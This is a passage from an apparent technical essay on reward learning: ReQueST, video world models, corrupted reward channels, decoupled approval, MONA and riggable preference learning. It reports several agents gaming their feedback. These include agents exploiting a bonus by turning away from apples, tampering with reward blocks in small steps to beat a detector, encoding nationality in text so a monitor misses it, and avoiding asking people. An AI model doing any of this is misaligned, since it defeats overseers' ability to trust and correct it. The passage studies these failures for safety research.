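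All the unsafe events in ReQueST's training were accidental mistakes by the contractors who recorded the trajectories. Rahtz and colleagues also trained a new dynamics model without the recordings that contained these mistakes, and collected new sketches. The resulting agent was about as safe as the original. This partly answers Rohin Shah's objection that a model trained only on safe recordings will not generate anything unsafe for people to label. The remaining recordings showed the edge without any falls, and raters could mark any clip that came too close to it.

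In the dangerous-blocks game, the standard agent pushed the blocks apart and hardly did the task. ReQueST's agent was the only one that could do the task, though it touched the blocks fairly often in the small arenas. The comparison is somewhat lopsided, because the standard agent received its reward through the blocks, while ReQueST's agent got its reward from a neural network that the blocks could not affect. Any agent with a separate reward model would have had less reason to push them.

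The count of unsafe events also leaves out the trial runs used to tune the reward model. In principle, people can test a ReQueST agent in the learned simulator before they deploy it, but this simulator was not faithful enough, and the reward model's error on held-out sketches was a poor guide to the agent's performance. Rahtz and colleagues therefore chose the reward model's settings by running agents in the game itself. With a real robot, accidents in those runs would count too, although tuning a standard agent also takes extra runs.

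### Why three labels were not enough

Rahtz and colleagues also tried the original labels of good, neutral and unsafe, with "good" reserved for the moment the agent eats an apple. The resulting agent barely ate one apple per episode. Only about 10 of the 500 random clips showed the agent eating an apple, so the reward model had few examples of the task. With sketches, it learned from every frame in which an apple was visible.

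The same labels had worked in Car Racing, where the car constantly reaches new patches of road. When success is rare, random clips contain little of it, and searching for high predicted reward can't make up for this if the reward model hasn't yet learned to recognise success. Rahtz and colleagues suspect that such labels also make the search harder, because small changes in the actions don't affect a reward that jumps only when an apple disappears. A person steering the agent in the learned simulator, as in the experiments by Kazantzidis and colleagues, could make it walk up to some apples and eat them.

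Sketches caused a different problem because they rewarded the agent for being near an apple, so the best policy would be to stand next to one and never eat it. The reward model took one image at a time as input, so it could not reward eating, which is a change between two images. The researchers added a programmed bonus of 100, which the agent received when the predicted reward reached 0.7 and then fell to 0.1 or less within 15 steps. That pattern normally means that an apple was close and then vanished. The bonus is larger than the value of standing next to an apple, which is at most about 63 because the agent planned 100 steps ahead with a discount of 1% per step.

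The agent sometimes exploited the bonus by walking up to an apple, turning sharply away so that the predicted reward dropped suddenly, and then looking back to do it again. More careful rating would not have prevented this, because the instructions told raters to draw 0 as soon as the apple was out of view. Even a correct sketch therefore produces the drop that triggers the bonus.

### Recognising a danger that somebody else defined

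The instructions gave a score for each situation, so the sketches record the contractors' estimates of distance and danger and hardly anything about their own wishes. These estimates are still useful, because it would be hard to write a program that computes the distance to the nearest apple from pixels. The experiment shows that people can recognise apples and cliffs in generated video well enough to train a working agent.

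It provides much less evidence that imagined trajectories can uncover preferences nobody has stated. In the trolley example, the learner queries the rater because it has not yet learned what the rater values. Here the researchers knew from the start that the edge and the blocks were dangerous, and told the raters so. To test whether imagined trajectories can uncover unstated preferences, they could have let people score the clips by their own standards and checked whether the second round revealed any preferences that were not in the instructions.

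Only one contractor drew the sketches in each round, and the researchers trained all three reward models for each environment on the same sketches. The results therefore don't show how much performance depends on the rater. No baseline tests the effect of the second round separately, so it is unclear whether the 200 optimised clips were more useful than 200 additional random ones would have been.

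In a racing game studied by Kazantzidis and colleagues, two labellers saw the same 600 pairs of clips from a learned simulator. Both skipped 172 of them, for reasons that included visual errors and ambiguous situations. Among the pairs that both people answered, they disagreed on 6 of the 293 (2%) where at least one clip showed unsafe driving, and on 22 of the 97 (23%) where both clips were safe. They shared rules, so this too is mainly a test of recognition, but it suggests that people can agree on danger in generated clips even when they differ about which of two safe drives is better.

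Kazantzidis and colleagues built this difference into their questions. The labeller first said whether each clip was safe and gave a preference only if both were. A preference based on safety counted as certain, and any other as 75% probable. Each query took about half a second longer than a plain comparison. The resulting car spent significantly less time on the grass but also covered less road. It still almost never left the road when the researchers deliberately corrupted 60% of the answers about pairs of safe clips, but it no longer drove safely when they corrupted more than 15% of the answers that involved danger.

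### A correct answer about a false video

As in the maze with the faulty wall, a rater can judge a clip correctly and still mislead the learner. Suppose a robot arm picks up a cup in 10 of 20 real attempts, but the dynamics model wrongly shows 5 of the 10 failures as successes. A careful rater will count 15 successes in the generated videos. Asking three raters instead of one would not correct the error, because all three would see the cup in the gripper in those 5 videos.

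The effect of a false video depends on what the reward model scores. Rahtz and colleagues' reward model scored single images. An image of a nearby apple deserves a high score however the agent got there, so the label stays correct and only the agent's planning suffers. If a reward model also takes the action as input, as in the racing experiments, a video that wrongly shows a careless grasp succeeding can teach it that the grasp is a good one.

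In the apple game, the errors were often easy to see. Apples appeared and disappeared, and long clips sometimes turned into a jumble of colours. Raters were instructed to draw 0 if the video was too blurry to follow, and to treat an apple that vanished and then reappeared as a new one.

Such rules keep the sketches consistent, but they give a blurred scene the same score, 0, as a harmless view of a wall, so the reward model learns that blurred scenes are harmless. The agent plans with the same dynamics model, so some of the futures it considers will also be blurred, and the reward model will score them as neutral even if the blur hides a fall. Kazantzidis and colleagues' option to skip a clip is better, since the reward model then gets no label instead of a wrong one.

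Skipping only works for errors that people notice. Bhamidipaty and colleagues cite a benchmark with 67,000 human annotations as evidence that people reliably spot violations of physics in generated video. But a video can be smooth and physically plausible and still be wrong about whether a particular grasp would have held. A rater can't detect that error without knowing what would really have happened.

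### Helicopters and porcelain cups

Rahtz and colleagues discuss two cases in which their approach would have difficulty, the first of which is flying a helicopter. Twenty contractors could explore the apple game because anyone can walk around an arena, but few people can fly a helicopter safely. Ordinary exploration would also not be enough for aerobatics, because the helicopter behaves differently during those manoeuvres. An expert would have to fly them to train the dynamics model. The expert would not need to fly them perfectly, but needing an expert at all removes much of the advantage over learning from demonstrations.

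The second case is a robot that holds a porcelain cup high above a stone floor. There is no safe way to record a near-failure, as there is near the edge of a cliff, because there is hardly any state between a held cup and a falling one. Staged recordings with plastic cups would help only if the dynamics model treated both kinds of cup alike, and the rater would have to know that porcelain breaks.

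The agent might instead stay so close to well-rated behaviour, such as carrying the cup with the gripper closed, that it never needs to learn about dropping the cup. This does not work if the danger lies on the way to the goal, as the red blocks did. Both cases also assume that a rater would recognise the danger on screen, but raters may miss subtler kinds of tampering.

### Robots in generated video

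Video models have improved a lot since 2022, and robotics researchers now use them to predict how a robot would behave. For *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), a team at Google DeepMind adapted the video generator Veo to show what a two-armed robot would see if it carried out given movements. People watched 8-second generated videos and marked each as a success or a failure. The resulting ranking of eight robot policies agreed well with real trials. The team ran more than 1,600 real trials across all its experiments.

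The team also looked for unsafe behaviour by editing pictures of the robot's table to add hazards and letting a policy act in the generated video. The robot touched a person's hand when told to grab a red block quickly, and it closed a laptop with a pair of scissors still lying on it when told to close the laptop. The team then rebuilt these scenes with real props and saw the same behaviour. This is close to what Leike and colleagues had in mind in 2018, because people learned about unsafe behaviour from a scene made for that purpose, before a robot did any damage. However, the team used the videos to test existing policies, not to train a reward model.

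*SC3-Eval* (Tseng, Hussein and colleagues, 2026) checked the video model more strictly. Trained annotators scored real and generated videos of a robot clearing a table without knowing which were which. Across seven policies, the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.93, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. The model can also infer the robot's movements from a video, and the program stops the video if these differ too much from the commanded movements. A rater could hardly catch this error, because a video can look normal even when the robot isn't following its commands.

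A high correlation still allows large errors, since a video model that added 20 percentage points to every policy's success rate would have a correlation of 1 with the real rates. *DreamTrue* (2026) describes an upward bias in earlier models, which showed completed tasks after failed grasps. According to its fitted line, a policy that really succeeded 10% of the time would appear to succeed about 18% of the time, and one that really succeeded 90% of the time would appear to succeed about 91% of the time. When people labelled the generated videos, the paper's own model reduced the average error in success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points.

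*Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) also found that generated video made tasks look easier than they were. The Veo simulator instead predicted success rates below the real ones, and it sometimes made objects appear from nowhere. Because the bias can go either way, subtracting a fixed amount won't correct it. Errors that average out over a whole policy also matter more in reward learning, where each label is used to train the reward model on a particular piece of behaviour.

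### Models in place of raters

People cannot watch all the video that these systems produce. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) chained 324,000 short generated segments into full episodes, and three annotators scored each episode. The four-level scale put the outcome first, so a clean video with the wrong outcome scored lower than a distorted one with the right outcome. The annotators could apply this scale because they had the real outcome to compare with, which someone rating an untried trajectory does not have. In *Pelican-Sim 1.0* (2026), three annotators labelled 700 generated videos by what each one showed, regardless of whether it was an accurate prediction.

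Ma and colleagues then trained a vision-language model, which takes images and text, to imitate the annotators. It gave exactly the same score as people for 87.8% of more than 5,000 videos. A similar model without such training judged poorly whether objects touched and moved realistically, and its scores correlated slightly negatively with people's. *RoboWorld* (2026) used GPT-4o as the judge and found that it judged success less well when it also saw the view from the robot's wrist, where generated images had more errors.

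Automatic judges can still do well on average. In *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026), GPT-5 judged generated videos of six robot policies, and the resulting success rates correlated at 0.98 with the real ones. However, these policies had not trained in the video model, so they could not have learned its faults.

*World-Gymnast* (2026) trains robots by reinforcement learning inside a video model, without people to watch the clips and mark them down. GPT-4o judges whether each clip shows success or failure, and its judgement is the reward. The prompt notes that the video may contain errors, but the policy can still be rewarded for a false success if the video model generates something unrealistic or GPT-4o misjudges the clip.

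## Feedback on actions the agent does not take

A policy trained inside a video model can earn reward by making the model generate a misleading clip, and an agent in the real world can earn it by manipulating a sensor, a camera or a person. A second reason to ask people about behaviour the agent has not carried out is that the behaviour then can't distort their judgement of it.

### The robot in the shower

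Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, imagine a house robot that finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor. The sensor then shows the maximum reward, although nobody wants a robot in the shower. In their model, called a corrupt reward Markov decision process, every state s has a true reward between 0 and 1 and a corruption function C, which turns the true reward into the one the agent observes:

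$$R_{\text{observed}}(s) = C_s\big(R_{\text{true}}(s)\big)$$

C leaves the reward unchanged in most states, but in the shower it returns 1 whatever the true reward is. The same model covers a bug in a scoring program, an agent that deceives its supervisor, and an agent that takes over its own reward channel.

Without further assumptions, the robot cannot learn what to do. Its observations fit two worlds equally well: one in which every observed reward is correct, and one in which every true reward is 1 minus the observed reward because the corruption flips it. Whatever the robot does, its true rewards in these two worlds add up to 1 per step, so doing well in one means doing badly in the other.

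Limiting the number of corrupt states may not help much. Everitt and colleagues proved that an agent can still do almost as badly as possible when it knows that at most two states are corrupt, that it can reach any state and stay there, and that good states are common. This holds even if the agent tries to maximise the true reward and treats its observations only as evidence. With 100 states that might be corrupt, its average regret can be 0.99 per step, because it cannot tell which of them are corrupt.

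Visiting the shower repeatedly doesn't help either, because the sensor shows 1 there every time. By contrast, *Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching* (2026) considers random corruption, where an adversary has a small fixed probability of replacing each observed reward. If the agent keeps returning to a state, most of the rewards it observes there are uncorrupted.

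Everitt and colleagues argue that the problem arises because, in ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns a state's reward only while it is in that state. It therefore cannot use observations from other states to check the sensor's reading in the shower.

### Checking one room from another

With *decoupled feedback*, an agent in one state can receive information about the reward of another. We can draw this as a diagram with a dot for each state and an arrow from one dot to another if the agent can learn the second state's reward while it is in the first. In ordinary reinforcement learning, each dot has only one arrow, which points back to itself, whereas decoupled feedback adds arrows between dots, and several can point to the same dot.

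Everitt and colleagues assume that corruption depends on where the agent is and not on which state the feedback concerns. If at most q states are corrupt, the agent can then recover the true reward of a state under either of two conditions:

- it can observe that reward from at least one state that is known to be safe;
- it can observe that reward from more than 2q states.

In the latter case it takes a majority vote. At most q of the observations are wrong, so at least q + 1 are right, and the right ones all agree.

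Suppose the robot's house has three rooms, at most one of them is corrupt, and every reward is 0 or 1. The robot is useful in the kitchen and nowhere else. It asks about every room from every room and receives these answers:

| Where the robot is | Kitchen | Hall | Shower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Hall | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Shower | 0 | 0 | 1 |

An ordinary agent sees only the diagonal of the table, which has 1 for the kitchen, 0 for the hall and 1 for the shower. Four reward functions fit these values, because all three could be right or any one of them could be wrong. With decoupled feedback, taking the majority in each column gives the correct values of 1 for the kitchen, 0 for the hall and 0 for the shower. If the house had only two rooms, the robot could be sure of a value only when the answers from both rooms agreed. If two rooms could be corrupt, it would need answers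 from five rooms to guarantee a correct majority.

ReQueST can meet the safe-state condition without voting. The rater answers all its questions before the agent acts, so the agent has had no chance to interfere with the rater. Everitt and colleagues similarly suggest having people carefully evaluate situations while the agent is back in the lab.

A vote removes only the errors that depend on the agent's location. If the rater wrongly believes that robots belong in the shower, the robot will get the same wrong feedback in every room, and the vote will not correct it. The guarantee also applies only after many steps if the agent wanders at random to collect its observations. For 10 states, 4 actions and a journey of 3 steps between any two states, the proof's upper limit is about 49 million steps, though this is surely far more than such an agent would need.

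An agent that cannot get decoupled feedback can fall back on picking at random among the states with high observed reward, instead of going to the state with the highest. If good states are common and at most 0.1% of states are corrupt, its average regret is at most about 0.06.

### Asking about one action and taking another

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, apply the idea to single actions. Their agent learns from *approval*, the rater's opinion of how good an action is in the current state, including its long-term consequences. Because approval already accounts for the future, the agent picks whatever has the highest approval now and doesn't plan ahead for later approval. Each step of training goes as follows:

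1. The policy draws an action to take. It also draws a second action, independently and from the same probabilities, to ask about.
2. The agent carries out the first action, which may tamper with the feedback channel.
3. The rater judges the action that the agent asked about.
4. The agent receives this judgement, including any corruption, and makes the action it asked about more or less likely.

A simpler way to get the same protection would be to describe each action to a person and wait for a verdict before acting, but decoupled approval doesn't require waiting.

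To see why it works, take an example of theirs with two actions. Working has a true approval of 1 and tampering has 0, but whenever the agent tampers, 10 points are added to the feedback for that step. In ordinary approval learning, the agent asks about the action it takes, so working gets 1 and tampering gets 10. With independent draws there are four combinations:

| Action taken | Feedback if it asks about working | Feedback if it asks about tampering |
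|---|---|---|
| Work | 1 | 0 |
| Tamper | 11 | 10 |
| Average, if it tampers half the time | 6 | 5 |

The corruption raises both averages by 5 and leaves the true difference of 1 intact. If the agent tampered only a tenth of the time, the averages would be 2 and 1. In general, tampering does not change the expected update, provided that the corruption adds the same amount to the feedback whichever action the agent asks about.

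The action the agent takes and the action it asks about can easily stop being independent. Uesato and colleagues also built a version on Q-learning, a method that keeps a running estimate of each action's value. The agent draws both actions from the same policy, which changes during training. When the policy favours tampering, the agent tampers more and also asks about tampering more, so over the whole run, questions about tampering coincide with inflated feedback. Giving more weight to answers about actions the agent rarely asks about corrects this. With the correction, the agent's estimates favoured working more than 80% of the time in 98 of 100 runs. Without it, they did so in 15 runs, and with ordinary approval learning, in none.

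### Apples and loose blocks

The main experiments used REALab, a simulated 3D world that stores the agent's feedback as the distance between two blocks, much as in the dangerous-blocks game described earlier, so an agent that pushes or throws a block changes its own feedback. The task is to gather small apples worth 1 point each, then stand on a sensor that opens a door and collect a large apple worth 10. A network trained on the true reward served as the rater, and its ratings did not take tampering into account.

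| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning, true reward that blocks cannot affect | 6% | 14.8 |

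The agent in the last row has nothing to gain from the blocks, so its 6% is presumably accidental contact. One of the decoupled agents reached the same level. But most of the improvement over ordinary reinforcement learning came from approval itself, because an approval agent doesn't plan ahead and so has no reason to seek out a block. Without decoupling, it tampered only when it came across a block on its way to the apples, and decoupling removed most of these cases. Each result averages only two training runs, but the approval agents' tampering rates varied by less than 3 points between runs.

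The detector's results are a reason not to rely on raters to catch tampering. The detector caught all the tampering by an agent trained without it, but the agent trained against it learned to shift each block a little at a time and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

REALab is probably an easy test. *REALab* (2020), the paper that introduced the platform, acknowledges that the blocks are less involved in the task than people are in real tasks, which makes tampering less likely.

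### What decoupled approval does not prevent

The guarantee fails for an action that improves only the feedback about itself, such as persuading the rater that persuasion is harmless. Suppose working is rated 1 and tampering 0, but tampering adds 10 points to ratings of tampering and nothing to ratings of working. If the agent tampers half the time, tampering's average rating is 5, which is higher than working's. If it tampers less than a tenth of the time, the average is below 1 and training still discourages tampering. Uesato and colleagues suspect that the method often works for this reason even where their assumption is false, but they haven't proved it.

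The method also doesn't teach the agent to avoid tampering. It only removes the reward for tampering, so a rater who notices it should still give it a low rating. And the rater has to approve of the right things, which is harder for an action the agent doesn't take, because the rater has to imagine what would have followed. In the experiments, the rater was a program that had learned from the true reward, so the results don't show whether people could do this.

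Decoupled approval does little to reveal unfamiliar behaviour either. The agent asks about actions drawn from its current policy, so it won't ask about actions it would never take. To get feedback on those, a learner still needs the acquisition functions and generated trajectories described in earlier sections.

### Approval that ignores the outcome

Decoupling doesn't seem to have become common practice. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of learning from rewards, still lists it as a direction worth exploring against reward hacking. The closest recent work is *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), which keeps the short-sighted agent and the far-sighted approval but asks the overseer about the action the agent takes. It protects the judgement differently, by having the overseer judge each step on its likely consequences and never on its actual ones.

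In one test of MONA, a language model rewrites a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepts or rejects the loan using only the rewritten text. In the training data, nationality predicts the correct decision perfectly, and cash flow predicts it 70% of the time. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to encode nationality in the tone of the rewritten text, and a monitor didn't notice. With MONA, the model's decisions did not depend on nationality.

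Farquhar and colleagues then tried a variant they describe as conceptually related to decoupled approval. A frozen model finished each task, and the result served as the approval for the summary. The model in training could no longer coordinate with its own later steps, but it learned to coordinate with the frozen model, and the encoding came back. Separating the agent from the process that scores it is therefore not enough if the score still depends on the consequences of the action.

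An agent that ignores outcomes can't learn good strategies that its overseer fails to foresee. For example, it would struggle to learn a famous move by the Go program AlphaGo that top players at first took for a blunder. MONA also doesn't stop an agent from misleading the overseer within a single step.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) tested a learned classifier as the source of MONA's approval, using a small game in which an agent can block a camera and score twice. In the original results, ordinary training led to this trick in 91.5% of episodes, while agents trained using MONA with perfect approval never used it and did the task as intended in 99.9%. With the learned classifier, the best agent also never used the trick, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, so it may not have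 learned the game yet.

### Choosing which parent to ask

In all of this, the agent does not choose its questions to get particular answers. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) examine what happens when an agent learns its reward while pursuing it, and asking questions is one of its actions.

Their example is a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts whichever goal the parent names. Being a banker is easier and brings a reward of 10 if that is the goal, while being a doctor brings 1 if that is the goal. What the child should make of the answer depends on what the parents would say:

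- **The parents agree, but the child doesn't know on what.** Asking either one reveals a fact that was settled beforehand. Learning is *uninfluenceable*: the environment determines the reward function, and the agent's actions only provide evidence about it.
- **The mother would say banker and the father doctor, and the child knows this.** The child picks a goal by picking a parent. Learning is *riggable*: the reward function that the agent can expect to end up with depends on what it does.
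- **Each parent is equally likely to say either, independently.** The odds are 50/50 whomever the child asks, so learning is *unriggable*. But it is not uninfluenceable, because when the parents disagree, the choice of parent still decides the goal.

A riggable learner will give up reward to get the easier goal. Suppose asking the mother loses the child 1 point whatever the goal turns out to be. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 point the child would get by asking the father. Yet by the standard of either career, asking her only lost the child a point.

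Armstrong and colleagues trained agents on a version of this in a small grid. Money lies one square north of the agent and a stethoscope one square south. The agent asks the father by moving one square west or the mother by moving two squares east, and each move reduces its reward by 0.1. The researchers treated the mother's answer as the correct goal. For comparison, they trained a second agent whose goal was whatever the mother would say if asked.

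| What the parents would say | What the ordinary agent does | Its reward by its own reckoning | Its reward by the correct goal | Reward of the comparison agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother banker, father doctor | Walks to the mother for an answer it can predict, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both doctor | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Either answer from each, independently | Asks the father, who is nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

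The agent's refusal to ask is the most worrying result for anyone who hopes an uncertain agent will consult people. This agent can predict that both parents would say "doctor", but as long as they haven't told it so, it counts the money as worth half of 10. It therefore avoids the parents.

Unriggable learning can still go badly wrong. Suppose a coin flip decides whether a chess program plays white or black, and it should try to win with that colour. Before the flip, it can swap the goals so that it is rewarded if the other side wins. The odds of being rewarded for a white win remain 50/50, so the learning is unriggable, but the program will swap because losing on purpose is much easier than winning. A comment on a forum post by Armstrong suggests that in unriggable learning the agent's choice has no effect on the reward function on average, while in uninfluenceable learning it has no effect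 in any single case.

The comparison agent illustrates a general repair: define the goal by what people would have said if the agent had followed some fixed default policy. For example, an agent could maximise the reward that people would have written down in an hour's time if nobody had switched it on. It can still forge a note, but the forgery gives it no evidence of what they would have written. The repair requires precise definitions of the default and of what counts as an answer, and an agent that can work out what would have happened. It is also hard to reconcile with ordinary feedback, which people give while the agent is running. Armstrong and colleagues expect that any process people can modify during that time will almost certainly be riggable.

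### Asking to learn and asking for a convenient answer

Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, offer a test that separates the two. Deciding to look in the fridge should not change anyone's estimate of whether there is milk in it, although seeing the milk should. Likewise, an agent's belief about the reward, averaged over the answers it expects, should be the same after a question as before:

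$$P(R) = \sum_{\text{answers}} P(\text{answer}) \, P(R \mid \text{answer})$$

The delivery robot from earlier gives equal odds to speed and the lawn and treats answers as 90% reliable. A fair question is equally likely to move its belief in speed to 90% or 10%, so the average is 50%. If the robot finds a wording to which 90% of customers reply "speed" whatever they want, but still treats answers as 90% reliable, its belief in speed will average 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. The question fails the test because the robot can tell before asking that it will push its belief towards speed. A robot that allowed for the effect of the wording would learn nothing from the answer and stay at 50%.

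Everitt and Hutter make this a rule. The agent may take an action only if the probabilities it predicts for the feedback match those implied by its beliefs about the reward. Here it predicts a 90% chance of "speed" but its beliefs imply 50%, so it may not use that wording. They proved that an agent under this rule has no incentive to corrupt its evidence. The proof covers a single action and assumes that the two sets of probabilities match whenever the feedback is honest, that at least one permitted action exists, and that feedback goes wrong only if the agent deliberately interferes with it. The rule constrains only averages, so preventing a manipulation like the chess program's, which leaves the average unchanged, requires the stronger, uninfluenceable kind of learning.

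The selection rules from the earlier sections differ in how exposed they are to this problem. Information gain doesn't depend on which answer would suit the agent, and it scores a question zero if the learner can already predict the answer, so it would never send the child to the mother in the first case of the grid experiment. But it doesn't protect against a wrong model of the rater. A robot that wrongly trusted the loaded wording would score it at 0.53 bits, the same as the fair wording. ReQueST's four scores also don't depend on what the agent could earn from an answer, and no agent is acting while the program asks.

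Scoring a question by the reward the agent can expect after the answer, as *APRIL* does with expected utility, needs more care. The score is sound if the answer reveals a reward that was already fixed. But if the answer determines the reward, the score favours questions whose answers will make the reward easier to get. For example, an agent rewarded for pursuing whichever career a parent names would ask the parent who will name the easier one.

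All of these rules also assume that asking people a question doesn't change their view. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) describes an experiment that tried to influence people's preferences between two paths by changing only the question they were asked. Candidate wordings included which path "reflects better decision-making" and which "has better immediate outcomes". Researchers can openly choose the question that fits what they want to know, but a program rewarded for the answers could choose whichever wording favours what it already does.

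An agent that supplies the options people compare can influence their answers even if it has no control over the questions. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) showed that raters can reinforce a language model's bias when its better responses also carry that bias, because they compare only what the model wrote and their choices don't record why they preferred a response.

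## Unfamiliar responses from language models: ask, or presume them bad

A rater who compares two responses from a language model can only choose between the ones on the screen, so a lot depends on which responses get there. In one way this is easier than choosing trajectories for a robot, because a strange response does no harm while only a rater reads it, and nobody needs a dynamics model to generate it. (This doesn't hold for a model that works as an agent and runs commands as it goes.)

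The difficulty is the number of possible responses. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 10^47 responses of ten words, nearly all of them gibberish. The only practical way to find sensible ones is to have a language model write them. A program can let the model write a few responses as usual and pick the most informative pair, or it can make the model write responses it would rarely write otherwise. The first method takes little computation but misses rare responses. If the model writes a certain response once in 10,000 samples, a batch of 16 samples will contain it only 0.16% of the time.

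### Matching 200,000 labels with 20,000

Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, picked pairs in this way at Google DeepMind. They trained a language model with 9 billion parameters on fewer than 20,000 comparisons, and it did as well as one trained by an older procedure on 200,000. They compared four procedures:

- **Offline.** The starting model writes all the responses. The program fits a reward model to the comparisons and then trains the policy on it.
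- **Periodic.** After every 25,600 comparisons, the program trains a new reward model and a new policy from scratch. The new policy writes the next responses.
- **Online.** After every 64 comparisons, the program adjusts the reward model a little and then the policy a little. The policy writes 16 responses to each prompt, and the rater compares two of them, picked at random.
- **Information-directed.** This works like the online procedure, but the program chooses which two of the 16 responses the rater compares.

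To choose well, the program has to estimate where its reward model is uncertain. A hundred separate reward models of this size would take far too much computing power, so the researchers used one large network with a hundred small ones on top, which added less than 5% to the number of parameters. Each small network has a part with fixed random weights and a part that is trained. The random parts make the networks' predictions differ until they have enough data to agree.

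Sixteen responses make 120 pairs. For each pair, every small network z predicts the probability that a rater would prefer response y to response y′, and the program picks the pair for which the predictions vary most:

$$(y, y')_{\text{query}} = \arg\max_{y,\,y'} \; \mathrm{Var}_z\big[P_z(y \succ y')\big]$$

This method also uses ensemble disagreement. One prompt asked whether a comment about drinking water was positive or negative. The pair of responses with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which would have wasted a rater's time. The pair with the highest variance was "positive" and "Neutral."

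The online procedures also needed a fix, because earlier versions improved for a while and then collapsed. Their update makes a response more likely if the reward model gives it a better than even chance of winning, and less likely otherwise. Asghari and colleagues added a small positive constant to this signal, and the procedures no longer collapsed.

They also projected that a million comparisons with their method would match a billion with the offline one, a thousandfold gain. This is an extrapolation from curves of the form

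$$\text{win rate}(n) = 1 - 0.5\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b}$$

where n is the number of comparisons and a and b are fitted constants. The experiments had 200,000 training prompts with one comparison each, so the offline curve would have to hold for 5,000 times more data than that. The projection is also very sensitive to b. A tenfold gain at 20,000 comparisons and a thousandfold gain at a million imply that b is about 2.2 times as large for the new method as for the offline one. If the true ratio were 1.8, the gain at a million would be about 230.

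The rater was a reward model based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human judgements. The same model scored the final policies, so the experiment shows how quickly the method learns this model's preferences. The researchers picked a large model so that its preferences would be complicated, like people's. But its choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, as the learner assumes, and it rates any response, however strange.

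### How much of the gain comes from better questions

The tenfold gain is the information-directed procedure's advantage over the offline one, so it reflects several changes. With online updating, raters see responses from an improving policy. The online policy also learned from the best and worst of its 16 samples, whereas the offline policy learned from random pairs.

Only the step from the online to the information-directed procedure comes close to isolating the effect of choosing which questions to ask. Asghari and colleagues show this step as a gap between two learning curves but don't give a separate number for it. They describe the gains from online learning and from directed exploration as enormous, but the factor of ten is the gain from both combined.

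Their method also explores only responses close to what the policy already produces. At each step of a response, it samples from the policy's five most likely tokens (words or parts of words). A response that needs an unlikely word can't appear among the 16, however informative it would be. The range of possible responses shifts during training as other words become likely.

The most uncertain pair is not always the best one to ask about, either. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, point out that uncertainty about the size of a difference is harmless once the order is clear. Suppose a learner believes that response A beats B by 1 to 5 points, and that C's lead over D is between −0.5 and 1. The range for A and B is wider, but the learner already knows that A is better, so it should ask about C and D. Zhao and Jun score a pair by half the width of its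 range minus the distance of the estimate from zero, which gives 2 − 3 = −1 for A and B, and 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 for C and D.

Asghari and colleagues' rule would probably pick C and D too, because it measures the spread of probabilities instead of rewards. The two ranges correspond to probabilities of 0.73 to 0.99 and 0.38 to 0.73.

Zhao and Jun's rule can save many labels. They describe a case with d unrelated pairs, one of them nearly tied with a gap of ε. Always asking about the widest range takes on the order of d/ε² labels, while their rule takes about d + 1/ε². For 100 pairs and a gap of 0.1, that is 10,000 labels against 200, ignoring constants and logarithms. However, their goal is to rank every pair correctly. Someone who wants a better policy has little use for a label that settles a near-tie between two mediocre responses.

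Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, therefore consider both strength and uncertainty when choosing which responses to compare. Their program picks the response that scores best under a random draw from its probability distribution over rewards, then pairs it with a rival that is both strong and uncertain. When they used the method to optimise a standard mathematical test function, weighting strength and uncertainty equally required the fewest queries. They also tried it on a language model with only 70 million parameters.

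### Paying the model to write something new

Researchers add an exploration bonus to the model's training to elicit responses that it rarely writes. These bonuses should favour unfamiliar responses, but some don't.

In one common version of the exploration bonus, the reward model is trained to fit the comparisons and also to give the best available policy as high a score as possible. That score includes the usual penalty for straying from the starting model. Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, proved that with the standard form of this penalty, training leads to the same policies with or without the bonus. With several other forms, the bonus pushes the policy towards what the starting model already writes most often. The penalty keeps the best policy close to the starting model, so the easiest way to raise that policy's score is to raise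 the rewards of common responses.

Methods built on this idea have often worked anyway because their programmers used approximations that happen to avoid the problem. Li and colleagues propose a family of corrected bonuses. The simplest penalises the new policy for giving high probability to responses taken from the starting model, which leaves more probability for other responses. With a reward model as the rater, this raised the win rate against the starting model from 78.4% to 81.0% for one language model and from 73.1% to 74.3% for another.

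The gain was larger where good responses were rare. Li and colleagues took about 17,000 mathematics problems and removed those the starting model could solve within two attempts, leaving 12,000. They trained on pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. The table shows the share of test problems for which at least one of 16 attempts was correct, after training without a bonus and with the best of three corrected bonuses.

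| Test | No bonus | Best corrected bonus |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 89.8% | 93.0% |
| OlympiadBench | 57.8% | 65.8% |
| AIME 2025 | 23.2% | 29.5% |

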